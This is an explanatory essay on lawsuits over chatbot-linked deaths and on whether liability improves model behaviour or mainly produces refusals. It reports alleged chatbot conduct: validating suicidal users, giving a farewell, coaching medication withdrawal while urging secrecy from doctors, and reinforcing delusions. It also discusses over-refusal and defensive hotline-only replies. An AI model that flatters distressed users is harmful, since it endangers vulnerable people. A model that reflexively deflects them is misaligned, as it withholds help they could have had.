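# Do lawsuits over chatbot-linked deaths lead to better-behaved AI models or to more refusals?

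## The lawsuits and the legal claims they rest on

Families of people who died after long conversations with chatbots have sued the chatbots' developers. Do these lawsuits lead developers to build models that respond better to a person in distress, or do they mostly produce refusals, hotline messages and disclaimers?

Most of the litigation concerns two products. Character.AI, an app from Character Technologies, lets users talk with invented or imitated personalities. ChatGPT, from OpenAI, is a general-purpose assistant. Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represents several of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the coordinated California suits over ChatGPT arise from one version of the underlying model, GPT-4o. Both products run on large language models, programs that generate text using a very large set of numbers (the weights) fixed by training. None of the cases described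 below has reached a verdict. Nearly everything the public knows about the conversations comes from complaints, which give the plaintiffs' account.

### One message, three answers

Suppose a man has spent an hour telling a chatbot about a lost job and a divorce, and then writes that his children would be better off without him. The model might respond with harmful validation, agreeing with him and telling him that he has carried enough, that his reasoning is clear, and that it understands him in a way his family never has. Or it might give a bare crisis referral, saying only that it cannot discuss this subject and giving the number of a crisis line, after which the conversation stops. A crisis referral is any message that directs the user to a hotline or emergency service. Or the model might offer engaged help. It would ask him directly whether he is thinking of killing himself and whether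 he is safe tonight, disagree with what he said about his children, and give him the same number. It would also connect him to people by helping him choose a friend to call and work out how to begin the call.

A model's *disposition* is how it tends to respond, as a result of its training, across different wordings, contexts and long conversations. One good answer to one plain message is weak evidence of that disposition, because the model might have answered differently if the man had expressed the same thought as a joke, in a story, or three hours later. An *external safeguard* is a measure added around the model without changing its weights, such as a classifier (a second program that scans messages for signs of danger), a banner, an age check, or a hand-off to another model. A developer can produce the bare referral with a classifier alone, and the model itself might still have agreed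 with the man if the classifier had missed his message.

*Over-refusal* is declining or deflecting a request when a careful, competent answer would have helped. Whether the two-line reply counts depends on the person reading it. If he would have kept talking, and an hour of sensible conversation would have led him to ring his friend, the reply was an over-refusal. For someone who needs an ambulance, the phone number may be the most useful answer.

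### What a plaintiff has to prove

The families rely mainly on tort law, which lets an injured person claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury.

Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person or company would take. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the harm. Some plaintiffs use a variant, negligence per se, in which violating a protective statute counts as the failure of care. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists this claim in four of the first eight coordinated cases in California. All four cite the state's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one also cites manslaughter.

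A design defect is a flaw in a product's design, rather than its manufacture, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Under strict liability, the plaintiff must show that the design was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. One test for a defect is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. The parents in *Raine*, the best-known ChatGPT case, argue that ChatGPT did not (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). Another test weighs the design's dangers against its benefits.

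Under the second test, a claim depends heavily on a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible, safer design that the plaintiff points to to show the defect. Many states require one, but California lets a plaintiff proceed on consumer expectations without it. For a car, the alternative might be a shield around the fuel tank. For a chatbot, it could be a filter that ends certain conversations or a model trained to flatter less. Those two changes would give users quite different products.

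In the petition attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the California plaintiffs' lawyers list the alleged defects as a persistent memory that stores intimate details, mannerisms meant to convey human empathy, heightened sycophancy, a push towards ever longer exchanges, and availability at every hour. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or validate the user even when doing so is untruthful or against the user's interest. It describes a disposition more directly than the other items do, whereas a company can switch off memory without retraining the model.

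Failure to warn is liability for not telling users about a risk that the maker knew or should have known about. This claim can be hard to prove because the plaintiff must show that someone would have acted on a warning. Under Florida law, for example, a plaintiff who never read the product's label, or who already knew the danger, loses this claim.

Causation is the hard part of any suit over a suicide. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own deliberate act, which breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. Exceptions vary by state. A hospital or jail that has custody of someone may have a duty to prevent self-harm. A defendant may also be liable if the wrong brought on the mental state in which the person died, and some courts put more weight on whether the death was foreseeable. Even then, the plaintiff has to address what else was happening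 in the person's life, which may include years of illness before the person first used a chatbot.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company. Google had supplied Character Technologies with computing infrastructure and licensed its model in a deal announced at $2.7 billion.

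Her son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14. Garcia alleged that he was addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly with characters imitating figures from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He gave up basketball and spent more and more time alone in his room. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed his troubles on social media. He died by suicide in February 2024. In the last exchange that Garcia quotes, he asked a character what she would say if he could come home to her right now, and the character asked him to. Neither mentioned death in those lines, so a filter that looked only for words about suicide could have let them through.

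The defendants moved to dismiss. On such a motion, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so the May 2025 ruling did not establish what happened to Sewell. In the *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was aimed at Sewell rather than at his mother, Garcia. She let the other claims go forward, including negligence, failure to warn, product liability and a claim that Google aided and abetted the wrongdoing.

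Character Technologies had argued that its app was a service, which would have ended the product liability claims. Conway sorted Garcia's complaints into two groups. Some concerned content, such as the sexual conversations and what the characters said about suicide. Others concerned design: the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms, and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway allowed the product claims to proceed to the extent that they arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions in it. She added that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", so Garcia could still argue that the design caused harm through those conversations.

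Lawyers have read this passage differently. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a defence-side guide, reports that whether the chatbot was a product "remained open". Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats the ruling as a change in the status of software.

Conway's wording supports the second reading, within limits. She wrote that the app "is a product for the purposes of Plaintiff's product liability claims", and then attached the condition about defects and ideas. On whether the chatbot's output was speech, she said only that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was at this stage. She could have used similar wording for the product question if she had wanted to leave it open too. But the holding covers one app's design, under Florida law, on assumed facts, and it does not bind a court in California.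 Later courts will also have to separate defects from ideas, which is difficult because a company that trains a model to talk like a jealous lover has made a design choice that shows only in the model's words.

Her reasoning about duty may matter as much. The defendants had argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Florida law does not ordinarily hold one party liable for another's suicide unless it has taken custody of that person, and Garcia conceded that nobody at Character Technologies had physical custody of her son. Conway still found a duty because, on the facts alleged, the defendants had released the app to the public and so created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Florida law requires anyone who creates such a risk to reduce it or take precautions against it.

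The parties settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, before the court had reached the merits, so no jury or appeals court examined any of this.

Two federal defences could still stop suits of this kind early. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability as the publisher of content that somebody else supplied. Plaintiffs answer that the company's own model produces the chatbot's sentences, and that they are suing over design anyway. In the social media litigation, Mondaq explains, courts have let design and warning claims past Section 230 while barring claims about other users' posts. The First Amendment was the main defence in *Garcia*. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes the company's motion, which cited a long run of cases in which courts "consistently applied the First Amendment to dismiss" suits over harmful speech, some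 of them about a minor's suicide. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but found that the defendants had not explained why the words a language model strings together are speech. The free-speech organisation FIRE calls her analysis cursory in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and points out that a defendant who loses such a motion has no automatic right to appeal at once.

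### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the coordinated California cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. According to the summary of the complaint in Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, he had started using ChatGPT as a study aid the previous September. His parents allege that it came to encourage and even instruct him in self-harm, and that it failed to disengage when it should have.

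OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms of use.

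OpenAI cites Adam's history to dispute causation, and cites misuse and the terms of use to shift responsibility from itself to the user. It offers the crisis referrals as evidence that its product responded with care. The figure of 100 is weak evidence either way on its own, because a model can recommend a hotline a hundred times and still behave as the Raines describe in between. OpenAI asks for the chat history to be read in full, but no jury has yet had the chance to do so.

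Other suits followed within months. In November 2025 lawyers asked the California courts to bring eight suits, including Raine's, before a single judge. Five were over the deaths of Adam Raine, Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joseph Ceccanti (48). The other three plaintiffs sued over psychological harm to themselves. Shamblin's parents allege something close to the harmful validation in the example above. They say that when he told ChatGPT on the morning of his death that it was time, it replied with an affectionate farewell and told him he had done good.

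On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request and joined twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Coordination lets one judge manage similar suits from different counties (here Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda), so that the parties do not repeat the same disputes over documents and legal points in each case. OpenAI supported coordination. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing for the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was killed by her son after ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his delusions. Murphy did not rule on whether any claim was sound. He paused the cases, including challenges to the pleadings, until a coordination trial judge took over.

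That judge, now Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August 2026. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. Public reports up to late October 2026 appear to mention no ruling on the pleadings in these cases and no trial date.

The question Conway answered for Florida therefore seems to remain undecided for ChatGPT. OpenAI's filings describe it as a "software based service", and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the claims would fail if a court accepted this label. That is true of strict product liability claims but not of negligence claims, which do not require a product. In October 2026, OpenAI made the same argument in asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University,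 on the ground that ChatGPT cannot be a product, let alone a defective one (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026).

One case is proceeding in federal court alongside the coordinated ones. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, sued OpenAI separately over his death. OpenAI sought to have that suit dismissed in light of the state case, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he found "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything in the federal one. The ruling was procedural, but his reasoning bears on causation. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes a passage in which he wrote that whether the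 model encouraged delusions in a way that caused a mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused her son's suicide. If two deaths on the same day, after the same set of conversations, can require separate proof, a finding in one family's case will only partly carry over to another's.

### The suits of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private lawsuits in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations about suffering and death before he died by suicide. The plaintiffs in the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that the chatbot manipulated them for months and left them with psychosis. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) lists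 claims including product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy and manslaughter.

Another October suit concerns seizure medication rather than suicide. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her medication and urged her to keep the plan from her doctors. OpenAI's public rulebook for its models firmly bars them from reproducing copyrighted text, even if users ask, while its guidance on medical advice carries less authority. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the parents' argument that prescription advice should have had the same hard limit. On their theory, the missing safeguard was a refusal. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it had since discontinued the model.

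State governments have now also sued OpenAI, making a different kind of claim. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each announced a suit. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states filed separately but coordinated, shared counsel and used long identical passages in their complaints. They also counted five new private suits that week. Many of the states' accusations resemble those that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled with state attorneys general in August.

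The states accuse OpenAI of breaking their consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. An attorney general enforcing a consumer protection statute generally has to prove that a company's practices were unfair or deceptive. Unlike the plaintiff in a wrongful death suit, an attorney general can usually do this without showing that the chatbot caused a particular person's death. The states can therefore avoid much of the dispute over causation that is central to OpenAI's defence in *Raine*. They will instead have to show what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT and how far the product differed from that description.

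## The argument that liability pays for better-behaved models

The people who bring these suits usually want to change what developers do as well as win compensation. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lead lawyer, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that the family "wants this to never happen again to anybody else". The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents the Habib family alongside Tech Justice Law, says it wants to force technology companies to bring consumer safety "to the forefront" of their economic analysis and so design safer products. A company that expects to pay for a harm has a reason to prevent it, an effect that lawyers and economists call deterrence.

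Most of the theory behind this argument comes from scholars who were not writing about chatbot deaths. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* deals with disasters up to and including human extinction. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) covers AI harm in general and mentions chatbots and self-driving cars as the subjects of the first cases. Sharkey had already written in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that "few approaches hold as much promise as products liability" for preventing such harm.

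Cristina Frattone and Federico Ruggeri argue in Verfassungsblog's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (2025) that a ruling for the parents in *Raine* would steer developers towards business choices that serve people's wellbeing, though they call the outcome of such claims highly uncertain. The plaintiffs' lawyers know the chatbot cases best, but they are advocates, and they do not have to show in a complaint that a lawsuit will improve any model.

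### How a family's loss becomes a developer's cost

If a chatbot's flattery contributes to a death, the family bears the loss. The developer bears none of it unless somebody sues, and it may have earned money from the conversations. Adam Raine's parents say he paid for a ChatGPT subscription from at least January 2025 until he died. Economists use the term "negative externality" for a cost that one party's activity imposes on others. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, treats such costs as the central policy problem with the most advanced AI, and proposes the standard remedy of making whoever creates the cost pay for it. Damages do this for the part of the loss that money can measure.

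Who pays also matters. Legal scholars call the party that could have prevented a harm at the least expense the "cheapest cost avoider." Kyle Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, thinks that when an AI system gives careless financial or legal advice, the cheapest cost avoider may well be the developer or the adviser. The case for holding the developer liable seems at least as strong for chatbots that talk with people in distress. A teenager in despair is unlikely to notice that a model agrees with him too readily, and Sewell Setzer's therapist did not know about the app. Unlike a parent or therapist, the developer can study its logs, run thousands of trial conversations before a release, and retrain the model.

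Liability for damages lets the developer choose how to prevent harm. Weil prefers it to detailed regulation partly because officials understand the newest models less well than the companies that train them do. A regulator might order a warning on every screen, but a company that expects to pay damages for deaths has a reason to check whether the warning would prevent any.

The company also doesn't have to wait for a verdict before it acts. Weil writes that "the expectation of liability, not the actual damage awards" shapes its decisions. He wants legislatures to set the rules early because courts may take too long. In the chatbot suits, for example, developers still have no verdict from which to estimate what a death will cost them, two years after Megan Garcia sued.

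### The price of leaving a model as it is

Negligence law has a well-known way of stating when a precaution is worth taking. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide who should pay after a barge broke loose in New York harbour. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). On his formula, care is due when

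B < P × L.

A company is negligent if it skips a $1m precaution that would remove a one-in-ten chance of a $20m loss, because the precaution costs less than the expected loss of $2m. Juries rarely do this calculation, but lawyers argue about the cost of the precaution and the likelihood and size of the loss.

In an invented example with round numbers, a developer has a model that tends to flatter people in distress. If it keeps the model as it is, there will be ten harms that somebody could sue over. Retraining the model would cost $20m and reduce the number of harms to three. Where the law allows suits, each harm costs the developer $10m in expected payouts.

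| Choice | Harms | Cost without liability | Cost with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | 10 | $0 | $100m |
| Retrain it | 3 | $20m | $50m ($20m + $30m in payouts) |

Without liability, keeping the model costs nothing, and a developer that looks only at its own costs will keep it. With liability, retraining is $50m cheaper. (The table leaves out a third choice, making the model refuse to discuss distress at all, which might cost less than either.)

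Both negligence and strict liability give the developer a reason to retrain, though its total cost differs. Suppose a court would also value each harm at $10m. Retraining then prevents $70m of loss for $20m, so a developer that did not retrain would fail Hand's test. If it does retrain, and no other precaution is worth its cost, it has taken reasonable care. Under negligence it then owes nothing for the remaining three harms, and its total cost is $20m. Under strict liability it pays for those three as well, for a total of $50m.

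Strict liability and negligence give developers different incentives to look for safety improvements that nobody yet knows how to make. Suppose a $15m research project would find a way to prevent two of the last three harms. The project would save the developer $20m under strict liability but nothing under negligence, unless a court would call the company careless for not doing the research. Weil prefers strict liability mainly for this reason, since reasonable care requires a developer only to follow well-established safety practices. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he compares frontier AI development with blasting rock or keeping a pet tiger, where the law makes people pay for the damage even if they were careful.

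Strict liability for a design defect is often closer to negligence than its name suggests. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that under the American Law Institute's 1998 guidance, judges weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, much as Learned Hand's negligence test does. California's consumer expectations test involves no such weighing, however, so a plaintiff might recover under it for a harm that ordinary care would not have prevented.

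Scholars disagree about which liability rule suits AI. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Abraham and Sharkey want different rules for different uses. Mark Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many of his colleagues favour strict liability because they expect plaintiffs to find negligence or a defect nearly impossible to prove when nobody can see how an AI system reached its output. Geistfeld himself thinks the usual theory leans too far towards strict liability.

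Abraham and Sharkey argue that plaintiffs can meet the problem of proof without tracing how billions of weights produced a particular sentence, because a court can ask whether the company behaved reasonably or whether the design was defective. The lawyers suing OpenAI have taken this approach, basing their complaints on published rules, test scores and decisions tied to specific dates.

### What the complaints blame

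Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the Raines in October 2025, attributes Adam's death to OpenAI's choices in training, configuring and releasing GPT-4o. OpenAI denies responsibility.

The Raines' lawyers blame sycophancy and memory, two of the defects named in the coordination petition. They allege that OpenAI left memory on by default and that the model used what it stored about Adam to keep him talking. They say his use rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025. They also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was describing an update it released about two weeks after Adam died, so the admission is weaker evidence about the version he used than it first appears.

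The Raines' lawyers rely most on two changes to OpenAI's written rules. Guidelines from 2022 told ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content with a phrase such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with its public rulebook, the Model Spec. It told the model to give people space to feel heard, to offer crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and dealt with it in a section about taking extra care in risky situations. The lawyers say OpenAI made both changes to increase engagement, meaning the time and attention users give the product.

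The documents the lawyers quote can be read more charitably. The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, not every conversation with a suicidal person, and the later versions still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. OpenAI may have wanted its model to stop abandoning people who were asking for help. The lawyers' stronger argument may be that the rules conflicted. They say the model had to refuse self-harm requests while also assuming that users meant well and not asking them what they intended.

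The complaint also alleges that Altman moved the launch to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, cut months of planned safety testing to a week, and overruled staff who asked for more time. Tech Justice Law makes much the same allegation in its *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). It also alleges curtailed testing in its *Amended Complaint* (2025) for Allan Brooks, who survived a mental health crisis that he blames on ChatGPT. The repetition adds little evidence, because the complaints draw on some of the same public statements by former and current employees.

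A more specific allegation is that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single messages rather than long conversations. The Raines' lawyers infer this from the system card for GPT-5, a safety report that OpenAI published with that model in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling single-message requests for self-harm instructions and 73.5% on tests with several turns of conversation. The two tests may have differed in difficulty as well as length, so length may not explain the whole gap. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows.

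Displaying a hotline number above every conversation would have fixed little of this, because OpenAI's model would still have flattered people and the company would still have tested it for only a week. Edelson PC argues that crisis information made matters worse by giving "a false impression of safety" while the model behaved as before, and calls the parental controls that OpenAI announced after the suit "cosmetic". On the podcast Margin of Thought, Tech Justice Law's litigation counsel, Tiffany Brown, argued that disclaimers do not shield a company from responsibility.

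Better detection would not fully solve the problem either. The Raines' lawyers say OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and they blame the company for not acting on those warnings. But they also say the system gave the last photograph he sent a risk score of zero.

The court orders the Raines seek fit the deterrence argument less well. They include age verification, parental consent, reports to parents, prominent warnings, automatic endings to some conversations and hard-coded refusals that users cannot get around. They also include quarterly audits by an independent monitor, which might examine how the model behaves, but not training the model to flatter less. A developer looking only at this list would conclude that the family mainly wanted external safeguards and firmer refusals. A damages award would leave the developer freer to address sycophancy,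 but the complaint makes clear that it could also lose money for failing to refuse.

### What discovery can bring out

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. This process, called discovery, can show plaintiffs what a company knew. In a chatbot case, they could ask for internal test results, messages about the launch date, and estimates of how many distressed users the model was handling badly.

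The Raines' lawyers allege that after May 2024 OpenAI's internal reports showed a sharp rise in conversations involving mental health crises. They allege this "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but cannot yet prove it. Discovery would show whether those reports exist. If they do, they are directly relevant to Hand's formula. A test result can show how likely the company thought a harm was, and an engineer's rejected proposal can show how little it would have cost to prevent.

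Discovery can therefore put pressure on a developer before anyone awards damages. If its staff found a flaw, proposed a cheap repair and got no answer, a jury that saw those messages could much more easily call the company careless, or worse. That gives the developer a reason to act on such proposals when they arrive. It might instead run fewer tests to leave less for plaintiffs to find, but that would be risky because inadequate testing is already one of the allegations, and ignorance alone would not defeat a failure-to-warn claim.

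The public may still learn little from discovery, because courts often let companies keep documents confidential and a settlement ends the process, as it did in *Garcia*. OpenAI had voluntarily published the test scores cited in the Raines' complaint, so discovery did not uncover them.

Families who sue have to answer demands too. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly asked for memorial guest list in teen suicide case*, OpenAI sought a list of attendees at Adam's memorial service and documents from it. The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment". Whatever OpenAI's reason, the request may deter other bereaved parents from suing.

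### Whether enough families sue and win

The developer's calculation depends on the expected payout per harm, which falls when parents don't sue. In the invented example, retraining costs $20m and prevents seven payouts, so it saves money only if each harm costs the developer more than about $2.9m. Suppose a successful family receives $10m, but only one harmed family in four sues and wins. The expected payout is then $2.5m per harm. Keeping the model costs $25m, while retraining costs $27.5m including the remaining payouts, so the developer keeps the model.

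Odds that low are plausible, because causation alone could defeat many suits. Abraham and Sharkey's answer to the problem of opaque models does not help here, because even people who understood exactly why a model wrote a sentence might disagree about whether the person who read it would otherwise have lived.

Many families will never make that argument, because they do not know about the conversations. The Raines found Adam's by searching his devices after he died. Their lawyers cite an interview in which Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. His rough figure does not show that the chatbot harmed any of them. But if it contributed to only one in a hundred of those deaths, that would be about 780 a year, far more than the number of families known to have sued.

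One reply is that courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish and deter. If only one harm in four leads to a payout, an award of $40m in each successful case brings the expected cost per harm back to $10m. The Raines are asking for punitive damages through the claims that Adam could have brought had he lived.

California law allows punitive damages only when there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. That explains the lawyers' interest in the Model Spec, where they can point to deliberate, dated changes. Edelson told TIME that relaxing the safeguards was an "intentional decision". In a statement quoted by Futurism, he said he expects to prove OpenAI acted with "full knowledge" that innocent people would die, which is far harder to prove than carelessness.

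Weil is less hopeful about punitive damages under current law. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer paper, he names two main failings of that law, the need to prove negligence and the limits on punitive damages. He thinks plaintiffs will be unable to show malice or recklessness in most AI cases, and notes that judges dislike punitive awards many times larger than the compensation for the harm.

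His proposed reform would let courts impose punitive damages, even without malice, when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have become a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. In his example, a system injures 100 people in a drug trial, at $100,000 each, and deploying it also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is $2bn, so each of the 100 plaintiffs would receive $20m in punitive damages. Most chatbot deaths would not qualify, because courts can already award compensation for a death and the chatbot may not have risked a larger disaster. But a similar problem arises when a developer never pays for many of the harms it causes, because compensation alone then deters too little.

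More suits would also raise the expected payout. Lawyers who have paid for experts and documents in one case can reuse much of that work in the next, which makes it worthwhile to represent families with weaker or smaller claims. Bernard and Hendrix report a proposed class action against OpenAI on 13 October 2026, the day before the eight states sued. Some plaintiffs never used the chatbot themselves. James Gates, for example, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). The state suits may affect the expected payout most, because they largely avoid the dispute over causation.

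A company that wants to save money should compare the payouts with the cost of preventing them. On that comparison, retraining is the better choice whether the company is worth $300m or $300bn. Even large payouts may still look small to a company of OpenAI's size. The Raines' lawyers say investors valued it at $300bn within a year of GPT-4o's release, which is 3,000 times the whole $100m in the invented example.

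Size matters more through the revenue a safer model might lose. If users like being flattered, the cost of retraining includes the subscriptions of those who leave. In the example, losing more than $50m would make it cheaper to keep the model and pay the families. Altman wrote in October 2025 that restrictions introduced for mental health reasons had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for many users, and promised a version closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. If the plaintiffs are right that sycophancy kept people talking, it also made OpenAI money, and damages would have to exceed that money plus the engineering costs for retraining to make financial sense.

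Bad publicity can offset some of that revenue, because parents, schools and employers may abandon a product they associate with deaths. A developer that plans to list its shares on a stock exchange must also describe important lawsuits to investors, who may worry less about one payout than about how many more will follow. But customers and investors can see a company's announcements far more easily than a model's disposition, so a developer might reassure them without retraining the model.

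In a comment on the summary of his paper, Weil accepted that his proposal has a related weakness, a potential "Goodhart problem", in which a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Companies might eliminate the smaller harms that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the catastrophic risk behind them. Similarly, a chatbot developer could train away the sentences that look worst in a complaint and leave the model just as inclined to agree with whatever a despairing user believes. To address this, Weil would make punitive damages depend heavily on whether the precautions that would have prevented the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. In a chatbot case, a court would have to ask whether the missing precaution would have changed how the model treats people in distress generally, or only what it said to one of them.

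## The argument that liability rewards refusal and paperwork

A developer that fears lawsuits over its chatbot's conversations with distressed people can stop the chatbot from having them. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Jess Miers and Ray Yeh predict that many developers will do roughly that. Miers is a computer scientist who teaches law at the University of Akron, where Yeh is a first-year law student.

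Proponents of this argument start with the people who already use chatbots for support. By their count, more than a million do so each week, mostly for anxiety, depression, relationship trouble or personal advice. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek treatment. Some fear for their careers or worry that a crisis line will send the police, and some think a hotline is too much for a passing thought. A chatbot is available at any hour, and users don't have to worry about burdening it.

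Some of a chatbot's many users will die by suicide whatever the developer does. If the law blames the developer for any conversation later linked to a death, Miers and Yeh expect it to choose answers that are easy to defend. They predict that the chatbot will refer users to 988, the American crisis line, at any sign of distress, or cut the conversation off. They think this can deepen shame and hopelessness, especially in people who already know the number and came looking for something else. They also expect developers to invest less in recognising suicidal thoughts and responding to them. The technology blog Techdirt agrees in *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*. They all fear *defensive practice*, which means acting to reduce the risk of being sued rather than to benefit the person served. The best-known examples come from medicine.

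Miers and Yeh describe the law as harsher than it is. To win, a family has to prove that the developer was careless or the product was defective, and that this caused the death, not just that the death followed a conversation. But the developer faces legal costs, discovery and headlines before anyone decides whether it was careful, so it might act defensively even if it expected to win.

A more serious problem is that their examples of forced responses come from legislation. They cite a California law that makes developers adopt a protocol for suicidal users, and a New York bill that would bar chatbots from discussions suited to licensed professionals. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* confirms that the California law, SB 243, requires referrals to crisis services. A developer that shows a hotline number to comply with that law would keep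 showing it even if nobody could sue over a chatbot death. Neither Miers and Yeh nor Techdirt points to a tort judgment that forced such a message, so their prediction about lawsuits rests on reasoning about incentives.

### Harms that leave no plaintiff

*Commission harm* comes from what a model says or does, and *omission harm* comes from help or information it withholds. Suppose the model agrees with the man who wrote that his children would be better off without him, and he then dies. His family may find the messages, as the Raines did, and a lawyer can read them to a jury.

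Now suppose the model gave him a phone number and ended the conversation. If he dies, the transcript ends with two polite lines, so his family has little reason to suspect the chatbot. A lawyer would have to prove that a conversation that never took place would have saved him. Most harms from omission are also probably much smaller than a death. A woman who tells nobody about her depression for another six months has lost a good deal, but she is unlikely to trace the loss to a chatbot that changed the subject.

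A developer cannot easily limit its refusals to dangerous conversations. According to Techdirt, roughly one in two people who take their own lives had told a doctor within the previous month or so that they were not suicidal. If doctors who know their patients cannot tell who is at risk, a developer that relies on refusal has to turn away many people whom a sensible conversation would have helped.

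The developer also gains little by helping them. If the man rings his friend and lives, he and his children benefit immensely, while the developer keeps a subscription he might have paid for anyway to get help with job applications. Damages make a developer pay for some of the harm it causes, but nobody pays it for the deaths it helps prevent.

This argument overlooks the revenue from long conversations. A company that profits from attention would lose money by turning away its heaviest users, so it has a reason to keep them talking. But it can earn as much from an evening of flattery as from one of good support, so revenue gives it much less reason to care whether the conversations help them.

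### Records of distress as evidence

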